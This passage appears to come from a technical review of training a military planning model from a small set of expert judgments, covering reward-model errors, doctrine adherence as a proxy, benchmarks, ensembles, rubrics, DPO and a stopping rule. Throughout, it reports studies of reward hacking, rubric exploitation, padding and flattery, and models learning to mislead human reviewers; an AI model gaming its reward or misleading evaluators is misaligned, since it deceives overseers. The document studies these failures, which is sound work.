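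They then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer base model, the full passages and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two settings, although they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

They attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs doesn't fit that explanation. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. The change of base model or the written reasoning must have mattered too.

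The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that cutting inputs is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage imitates a reviewer who has no time to read it. These points reasonably defend the experiment as a study of weak supervision, but they give little support to the claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect, because the 2024 paper did not mention either restriction.

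The experiment is still relevant to doctrine, because a reward model for doctrine may also have to give scores without the evidence in its input. GIPFEL-I can process about 200 pages at once, and the doctrine it should follow is more than 40,000 pages long. Imanov and colleagues do not give the limit for their reward model. If it is similar, at most half a percent of the doctrine fits in the reward model's input when it scores a plan, and for the rest it has to rely on what it learned in training.

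#### Newer evidence on persuasion

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (late 2026) describes models that were rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. On one test, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This is an extreme case of the risk, because a reward model for plans would not reward persuasion so directly.

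*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports more reassuring results about readers. In conversations without feedback, an assistant persuaded people 81 percent of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48 percent when it argued for a false one. People's reliance on unhelpful written hints fell from 29 to 4 percent when they received feedback on their answers, but did not change significantly when they didn't. Military planners usually get no such feedback, since few of the plans they approve are ever carried out.

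### Penalties for sound departures

General principles don't fit every situation. Suppose experts prefer the more doctrinal of two plans in 78 percent of comparisons. A reward model that measured only compliance with doctrine would then score 78 percent on held-out pairs while being wrong about every sound departure. A reward model that judged plans on their merits but made scattered mistakes could have the same accuracy. But optimising a policy against the compliance model would train it to avoid all departures from doctrine, whether they were sound or not.

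Experts can prevent this if they recognise good departures from doctrine and the training data includes enough of them. If 2 percent of the 12,340 comparisons depended on such a departure, there would be about 250 examples, spread over many kinds of scenario. Imanov and colleagues don't report how many there were, so we can't tell from their results whether the reward model learned to reward good departures.

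Researchers have studied the question more closely in medicine. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* examines drugs that prevent strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. After doctors began to mention the guidelines in their notes, they followed them more often but still departed from them in many cases. Stricter adherence would help if those departures were mistakes, but it could do harm if the doctors knew something about their patients that the guidelines leave out.

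Guidelines can also offer little help in hard cases. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* that guidelines often don't cover complicated patients, partly because clinical trials tend to exclude people at higher risk. Yet a fifth of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, have at least five chronic conditions. Doctrine publications that treat blockades, refugee crises and cyberattacks separately may cover a campaign that combines all three just as poorly.

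Some medical researchers therefore allow for judgment in their measures. *Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline* uses the word "adherence" because the term allows for legitimate departures, and it counts any rate above 90 percent as excellent. But training a policy to maximise adherence still rewards increases above 90 percent. If the last 10 percent consists mostly of sound departures, training will push the policy to follow the guideline in those cases too.

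### Outdated and one-sided doctrine

Imanov and colleagues write that major doctrine changes every five to seven years, while important new technologies appear every 18 to 24 months. Two to four generations of technology could therefore arrive between revisions. A reward model adds a further delay, because a model trained on comparisons that experts made under the old doctrine continues to reward adherence to that doctrine after a revision.

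The developers plan to update the planning model every quarter, but they don't mention collecting new expert comparisons or training a new reward model. Their update method also protects what the model has already learned, which helps preserve sound knowledge but could make an obsolete rule harder to replace. None of their tests compares the model before and after a change in doctrine, so the size of this problem is unknown.

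They do acknowledge a Western bias, which they put at 89 percent, and warn that it could produce poor strategies against non-Western opponents. The doctrine itself looks even more one-sided, since all 336 publications they describe come from NATO, the United States or allied countries. That is reasonable for planning NATO's own operations, which should follow NATO's rules, but it is a problem when the model has to predict an opponent, because a reward for Western doctrine may favour plans in which the opponent behaves like a Western army.

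Their panel came from 12 countries, which may help, but they don't name the countries. They also tested the smaller wargaming model against the recorded behaviour of opponents in historical conflicts, and its average alignment score was 0.85. That model did not go through RLHF, so the result is weak evidence of how a doctrinal reward affects the planning model.

### Grave violations hidden in an average

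The military figures give the clearest evidence that doctrine precision can hide severe violations. Human planners and Defense Llama have nearly the same precision, 68.3 and 68.9 percent, but Defense Llama's rate of severe violations is 2.4 times as high. GPT-4's precision is five points higher than the human planners', yet it has 66 percent more severe violations. A developer who chose by precision would have preferred both models to the humans.

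Imanov and colleagues count contradictions of the law of armed conflict, force protection or mission command as severe violations. Mission command is the principle that subordinates should decide how to carry out their commander's intent. Readers can't tell from a combined rate how many violations were bad practice, such as ignoring mission command, and how many were crimes, such as an unlawful attack.

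It is also unclear what GIPFEL-I's 1.2 percent is a share of. It can't be a simple share of the 127 test plans, because one plan would be 0.8 percent and two would be 1.6 percent. If it is a share of doctrinal statements and violations occur independently, a plan with 100 statements would have about a 70 percent chance of containing at least one severe violation.

Such errors would barely lower held-out accuracy. If 1.2 percent of the plans in the comparisons contained a severe violation, a held-out set of 1,234 pairs would include about 30 of these plans. Even if the reward model wrongly preferred all of them, its accuracy would be about 2.4 points lower than if it had ranked them all correctly, which is roughly the margin of error on a test of that size.

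### The case for rewarding adherence

Adherence still has advantages as a training signal. A reviewer can check a plan against a written principle today, whereas the plan's quality may become clear only in a war. Most plans are never tested that way, and a single campaign can succeed or fail by luck. Doctrine also contains legal limits that a planner must respect even when breaking them would bring a military advantage. It also helps units work together, because each can predict what the others will do. A reward based on the quality of one plan by itself could miss that benefit.

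The main alternative is to score plans in simulation, but a simulation score is also a proxy. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a language model excerpts from doctrine and scored its plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or sent back across. These scores measure results rather than wording, but they leave out civilians, supplies and anything else the game doesn't count.

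Newer work scores several qualities separately. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) reports plan quality, doctrinal alignment and the result of a simple wargame for 50 scenarios. But the wargame multiplies a force's combat power by its plan's doctrinal alignment, so more doctrinal plans win more often by construction, and the result can't be used as evidence that doctrine works.

#### Does following clinical guidelines help patients?

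Medical researchers can compare adherence with outcomes because they can follow large numbers of patients after treatment. *Clinical Practice Guidelines Adherence and the Impact on Health Outcomes in Oncology* combines 75 studies of cancer care. Patients whose treatment followed the guidelines died at a rate 36 percent lower than that of other patients (hazard ratio 0.64, 95 percent interval 0.59 to 0.70).

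This is encouraging for adherence as a proxy, but the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 97 percent of the variation in their results. For gynaecological cancers, the confidence interval ran from 0.53 to 1.08, so the benefit was not statistically significant. Doctors may also depart from guidelines because a patient is too frail for the standard treatment, which would make adherence look more useful than it is.

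The distortion can also make adherence look harmful. In *Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Treatment for Hospitalised Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Clinical Outcomes*, a study at one Australian hospital, 5.6 percent of patients who received the recommended antibiotics died in hospital, compared with 0.9 percent of the others. After the researchers matched 105 pairs of similar patients, the difference in hospital deaths was no longer significant, and deaths within 30 days were 12 percentage points lower with the recommended treatment. A developer who compared campaigns that followed doctrine with those that didn't would face the same difficulty, with far fewer cases and no good way to match them.

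The comparison with clinical guidelines probably makes doctrine look more reliable than it is. Many clinical guidelines rest on randomised trials, while doctrine draws mainly on history and professional judgment. An opponent can also read published doctrine and prepare for it, a problem that doesn't arise in cancer treatment. The cancer studies make it plausible that adherence is a useful guide to quality on average, but they can't show how much weight a reward for military plans should give it.

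### How MA-Bench evaluates planning

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use many yes-or-no requirements instead of a single judgment of adherence. Their benchmark, MA-Bench, covers mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a plan. Each of its ten invented scenarios includes ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts used US doctrine and these documents to write 1,257 requirements for the resulting briefs. Most describe something a good brief should contain, and the rest describe specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

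A language model marks each brief against the list, and style earns nothing. Requirements carry 9, 5 or 2 points according to importance, and mistakes cost 5 or 9. The score is

(points earned − penalties) / total points available

Suppose a list has three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one mistake that deducts 9. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three and makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44. Both get three of the four items right, so an unweighted average would be the same for both.

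The weights don't fully solve the problem of grave errors. An average scenario has about 720 points, so one critical mistake lowers the score by only 0.0125, and meeting one extra requirement of the highest importance makes up for it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore report the number of mistakes separately. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, but came fifth of 20 models on the overall score. Muse Spark 1.3, which had the highest overall score, made 3.5 per brief and got 62 percent of all items right.

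The models did better at finding facts than at drawing conclusions from them. They met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that needed a planner's inference. They did best on constraints, at 72 percent, and worst on identifying the information a commander would need for later decisions, at 31 percent. A reward for following stated rules would mostly train skills these models already have. About 60 percent of the failures on requirements were omissions, which a check for contradictions with doctrine would miss.

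Even this detailed marking depends on judgment. When four trained planners marked the same 190 items, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42, and they split evenly on 26 items. They agreed least on the gravest mistakes. On 22 such items, the majority of planners found the mistake 9 percent of the time and the marking model 45 percent. In their notes, the planners blamed confusing wording. The researchers corrected 13 items before the main test, but the published counts of critical mistakes may still be too high.

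MA-Bench also has no briefs written by human planners, so it can't show whether 62 percent is better or worse than a competent staff would score. Experts didn't rate whole briefs against the documents either, so the benchmark hasn't tested whether a higher score means a better analysis.

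## How can a small set of expert judgments be used more safely?

A developer who can't pay for more expert judgments can still reduce the harm a flawed reward model does. Some methods limit how much training changes the policy, some lower the scores of responses unlike those the experts compared, and others replace part of the reward with something easier to check. Most experiments testing these methods used tens of thousands of comparisons by crowdworkers or a gold model, so their numbers may not hold for a few thousand comparisons by experts.

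### Limiting how far the policy moves

Aouad and colleagues advise a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra labels increase the budget only a little. Doubling a data set adds 0.7 nats, and going from 3,000 comparisons to 12,340 adds 1.4.

The rule doesn't set the starting point, which depends on p, the share of responses that suit a given prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.0 nats if p is 100 percent and 3.4 nats if p is 1 percent. For best-of-n, those budgets correspond to about 8,000 and 80 samples. The rule is also a poor guide for PPO, which uses much more divergence for the same improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), some PPO runs went beyond 150 nats. A developer would do better to find a safe distance by experiment, then use the logarithm to adjust it when the number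 of comparisons changes. If experts' ratings peaked at 3 nats with 3,000 comparisons, 4.4 nats would be a sensible first guess with 12,340.

Finding that distance requires new judgments of the policy itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the direct method. Developers save versions of the policy, called checkpoints, at several points in training and ask people to compare them. Training should stop when people no longer prefer the later version, regardless of the proxy reward. In the paper's own runs, people preferred the trained models, but not by the margins the reward model predicted.

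Because such judgments are slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also tried a check that needs no new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored its responses with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the second model gave lower scores than the first. A gap like this suggests that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first reward model, but the check can't detect errors that both models share.

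### Pessimism and coverage

A reward model's scores are estimates, and some rest on much more evidence than others. A pessimistic method ranks responses by the lower end of each score's confidence interval, so to rank highly a response has to score well and resemble those the experts compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this method can succeed where using the estimate alone fails.

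The proof uses four abstract options. For example, they could be plans that may include a night river crossing, which lowers quality by 1 unit, and a reserve force, which raises it by 0.1.

| Plan | Night crossing | Reserve | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Suppose that experts compare A with B thousands of times and B with C only once. The A–B comparisons measure the value of a reserve but not the effect of the crossing, which both plans include. The reward model can learn about crossings only from the single B–C comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expert picks the worse plan in that comparison 27 percent of the time. When that happens, the reward model treats the crossing as an advantage, and the policy chooses A or B, which is at least 1 unit worse than D. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove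 that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times experts compare A with B. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, because nearly all the test pairs would also compare A with B.

The pessimistic score is

estimated score − c × uncertainty

where c sets the level of confidence. In this example, the uncertainty about a feature shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons in which the two plans differ on it. With 2,999 comparisons on the reserve and one on the crossing, the crossing is about 55 times as uncertain. Plans A and B therefore lose far more than D does, and with enough comparisons the policy chooses D. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

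This guarantee depends on coverage. The data cover a response well if the experts' comparisons varied the features that distinguish it from a familiar reference response. D is well covered although no expert saw it, because it differs from C only in having a reserve. The theorem requires coverage only of the best response, a much weaker condition than coverage of every response. If the best plan relies on something the experts never compared, the policy can be expected to do only about as well as the best plan the data cover. Pessimism would therefore lower the scores of sound but unusual departures from doctrine as well as reckless ones.

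Coverage can also help a developer decide which comparison to ask experts for next. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note that active learning would pick the pair whose feature difference is least covered by the existing data. In this example that pair is B and C, and one more comparison of them would give the reward model more information than another thousand comparisons of A and B would.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the whole reward model is a neural network, and their error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that more data does not remove. They suggest a KL penalty as a rough substitute. But the penalty measures distance from the baseline, and coverage depends on which responses the experts compared. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping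 or Herding?* (2023) that this distance is not a reliable guide to coverage when the compared responses came from a source other than the baseline, as they usually do.

### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models gives a practical estimate of uncertainty. If their scores for a response disagree, the data probably aren't enough to determine how good it is. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

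Suppose the five models score one plan at 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another at 1.5, 1.6, 1.6, 1.8 and 4.5. The second plan has the higher mean, 2.2 against 2.0, because one model greatly overrates it. Ranking the plans by their lowest score puts the first ahead, 1.9 to 1.5, and so does ranking them by the mean minus half the variance, 2.0 to 1.5.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reversed 25 percent of its labels to imitate human disagreement. Their reward models had validation accuracies between 60 and 75 percent. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, but using the mean did not when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 75 percent with noisy labels and 30 percent with clean ones. With PPO, using the lowest score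 or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. They pretrained five versions of each base model with different random seeds, then used human preference data to train five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models for each base model were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On summarisation, for example, the largest size averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same held-out accuracy can therefore produce quite different policies.

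Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one. Both worked better than single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too long when optimised for quality and too short when optimised for factual consistency, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. Every member of the ensemble had learned the same shortcut from the same data, so the members didn't disagree and the shortcut wasn't penalised. If officers tend to prefer longer plans, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all reward length.

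Few developers can pretrain five models, but they can train reward models from several existing base models made by different companies. This should expose some of the biases that reward models inherit from pretraining, although none of these experiments tested it. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as several scoring layers on one shared network. Judging by the pretraining results, ensemble members that share so much of their network are likely to share more errors.

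The reward models' scores need aligning before anyone combines them. Only score differences matter in the Bradley-Terry model, so one reward model could score every plan for a scenario five points higher than another. The lowest score would then always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

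### Fresh labels for a changing policy

Cautious scoring keeps a policy near the existing data, but developers can also extend the data by collecting labels on the policy's new responses. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added those comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy.

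They also ran a controlled test of whether the improvement came from newer data or from more data. One policy used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early models, best-of-n selections and policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A developer with a fixed number of expert judgments should therefore save some for the trained policy's own responses.

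Accuracy on the fresh comparisons will probably be lower. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues was right on 74 percent of test pairs from the early models, 70 percent from best-of-n and 67 percent from the weekly policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so this decline doesn't mean the reward model had become worse.

Fresh labels can fail if judges are asked too narrow a question. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses. The data included examples of what to avoid but few examples of excellent answers to difficult requests. Some early policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. Trained policies also write less varied responses, which leaves less to compare, so the team collected data from several checkpoints at once.

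#### Updating the reward model without new labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a kind of refresh that needs fewer resources, called R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model takes as input both the response and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing the text. After each training step, the method uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected response, and updates a small part of the reward model.

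Accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent with one policy and 78.6 percent with another. On a benchmark that corrects for length, the larger policy's win rate was 34.5 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for the same algorithm with a fixed reward model. These are substantial gains for very little extra computation. But the new labels come from the reward model itself. If it scores padded plans too highly, it will label them as preferred, and the update will strengthen the error. The method may help a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes, but it adds no new information about what experts want.

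In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead search for the reward model's mistakes. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, it chooses a likely next token that lowers the reward model's score. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. REFORM uses a second policy, trained on reversed preferences, in a similar way to produce bad responses that the reward model overrates. It keeps the responses that the reward model actually misranks and adds them to the training data with the correct ranking.

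They built these examples from only 5 percent of the original pairs. On two safety data sets, the new reward models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, and slightly less robust to capitalised words. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one set and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. Both drops are within the margin of error for 512 pairs.

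The search's weak point is its assumption that a policy trained to write good responses has written one. Two language models checked this assumption for harmful content, which is easier to recognise than a bad military plan. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the examples instead, which looks like a good use of scarce experts. From 3,000 comparisons, the same 5 percent would produce at most 300 examples to check. However, the search can't find every error, and it doesn't explain the ones it finds.

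### Rubrics and automatic checks

Experts can also write down what a good response should contain, in a rubric like the physicians' checklists of Lyu and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues developed this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). The reward is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a language model marks as met. Because the standard is written down, a second expert can correct it, and it doesn't have to be inferred from thousands of choices.

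The marker can still be wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong marker, and comparing the markers' judgments with those of a panel of three leading language models. On medical criteria, the weak marker agreed with the panel 82.9 percent of the time and the strong marker 92.1 percent.

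At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the marker newly graded as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak marker and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. With the weak marker, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. The errors followed patterns that a rubric writer can anticipate. The marker gave full credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion. It also accepted claims that the response implied but never stated, or a mere mention of the right topic. Short criteria with one requirement each should be harder to exploit.

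Even with the strong marker, the trained medical policy learned to include more content, whether or not it was true. When the panel of three models judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content.

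No clinicians judged these responses, and a language model wrote the training rubrics. But HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, has a similar though smaller imbalance, with 76 percent of the weight on presence. This casts some doubt on the gains Lyu and colleagues reported for their physicians' checklists, because they measured most of those gains on HealthBench. A policy can improve on two checklists while its answers get worse in ways neither covers.

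Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak marker, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising. But the panel's score also depended on the rubric, so the signal can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric.

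*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of it at each training step, so that a fixed template is no longer reliably rewarded. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that policies learn. It also presents a system for detecting these tricks in training output, but neither this system nor rubric dropout adds criteria that the rubric lacks.

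Software can check some requirements without a judge, such as whether a plan's fuel figures add up, whether it assigns one unit to two places at once, or whether a target is on a list of protected sites. It can check thousands of plans this way without using any expert time. If a plan breaks a hard rule, a developer should reject it rather than deduct points, because a policy can make up lost points elsewhere. A check covers only what its authors thought to encode. For example, a policy could pass the protected-sites check by giving vague coordinates, so the check should also reject plans with missing information. If nearly every plan fails at first, the policy gets the same reward for nearly all of them and learns little, so more supervised training should come first.

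### Direct preference optimisation

DPO avoids a separate reward model, but it doesn't avoid the problem of few labels. It reverses the formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy and reads a score, up to a constant for each prompt, from the policy's own probabilities:

implied score = λ × log(policy probability / baseline probability)

Training then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses. When λ is 0.1, a predicted preference of 78 percent requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to rise by a factor of about 314,000. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100 percent, so it provides no stopping point for training the policy.

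DPO needs less compute and is simpler to run than PPO, which matters to a small team. But win rates under DPO also rise and then fall as divergence grows. In the Icelandic legal study, the attorney ranked the DPO model lowest, although it had the best ROUGE score. DPO on fixed pairs never samples new responses, so it can find a plan better than those in the data only by generalising from them. A developer can have a reward model label fresh pairs for DPO, as Pathmanathan and Huang did in one of their tests, but the policy would again learn the reward model's errors. With either method, experts still need to judge checkpoints.

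### A plan for 3,000 comparisons

Suppose 20 experts can make a total of 3,000 judgments on plans for 500 scenarios. The developer sets aside 100 scenarios and five experts before any training. The following division combines the methods above, though none of the studies tested them together.

| Purpose | Judgments | Scenarios | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the first reward model | 1,600 | 400 for training | 15 |
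| Refreshing it with the new policy's plans | 400 | The same 400 | The same 15 |
| Held-out accuracy and agreement | 400 (200 pairs, judged twice) | 100 set aside | One from each group per pair |
| Judging checkpoints | 600 (three rounds of 200) | The same 100 | The five set aside |

Under the scaling law, keeping 1,000 of the 3,000 judgments out of training lowers the attainable gain by only about 3 percent, or 6 percent if p is 1 percent. An undetected decline in the policy could easily reduce the gain by more.

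Having two experts judge each held-out pair shows how often they agree, which the developer needs to know to estimate the noise ceiling. It also gives the reward model's accuracy separately for experts it learned from and experts it didn't. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 78 percent has a margin of error of about 5.7 points, so the test would detect only a large difference between the two groups. If the model is barely more accurate than always choosing the longer plan, the developer should stop there and use the remaining judgments for better training data.

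Otherwise, the developer trains a reward model from each of several base models, makes their scores comparable, and uses the lowest score for each plan. Automatic checks reject plans that break hard rules. Best-of-n is a good first optimiser because the developer can control its strength exactly and undo it immediately. Reasonable settings are 4, 16 and 64 samples, which give a divergence of at most 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2 nats. If the developer uses PPO instead, they can set checkpoints where the proxy reward has risen as much as it does with each of those three settings.

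#### A stopping rule

In the first round, the reserved experts compare 200 of the new version's plans with the baseline's. If they prefer the new version 67 percent of the time, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the true rate is probably between 60 and 74 percent. The margin grows to about 7 points if the two judgments on each scenario have a correlation of 0.2.

This is enough to show an improvement over the baseline, but not to rank checkpoints by their separate win rates. If one checkpoint beats the baseline 67 percent of the time and the next 62 percent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. Later rounds should compare each new checkpoint directly with the last one the developer accepted.

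A simple rule is to accept a new version only if experts prefer it in at least 114 of 200 comparisons, or 57 percent. Otherwise the developer stops and keeps the previous version. If the judgments are independent, the chances of acceptance are:

| True rate at which experts prefer the new version | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 55% | 31% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 67% | More than 99% |

The rule will often reject a small improvement, but that seems better than continuing to optimise against a reward model whose errors are unknown. After accepting the first version, the developer collects the 400 refresh comparisons on that version's plans, refits the reward models and continues to the next round.

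#### Separate limits for grave errors

A version can win 67 percent of comparisons and still make dangerous mistakes more often than the one it replaces. In each round, experts should also record dangerous mistakes in the 200 new plans, and the developer should set limits on them before training begins. The developer should not accept a version that exceeds these limits, however high its win rate.

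One confirmed case of an error that no plan may contain, such as an unlawful attack, is enough to reject the version. A second expert should confirm it, since the planners who marked MA-Bench disagreed most about the most serious mistakes. If experts notice every case, this rule has an 87 percent chance of catching a version that makes such an error in 1 percent of its plans, but only an 18 percent chance if the rate is 0.1 percent.

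For serious errors that a staff would normally correct, such as a wrong supply figure, the limit could be four in 200 plans. A version with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time, while one with a true error rate of 5 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time.

If experts find no grave errors in 200 plans, the true rate is probably below 1.5 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they would have to read about 3,000 plans without finding a grave error, which is as many judgments as the whole project has. For errors that rare, the developer has to rely on automatic checks where the rule is simple enough to encode, and on human review of every plan before anyone uses it.
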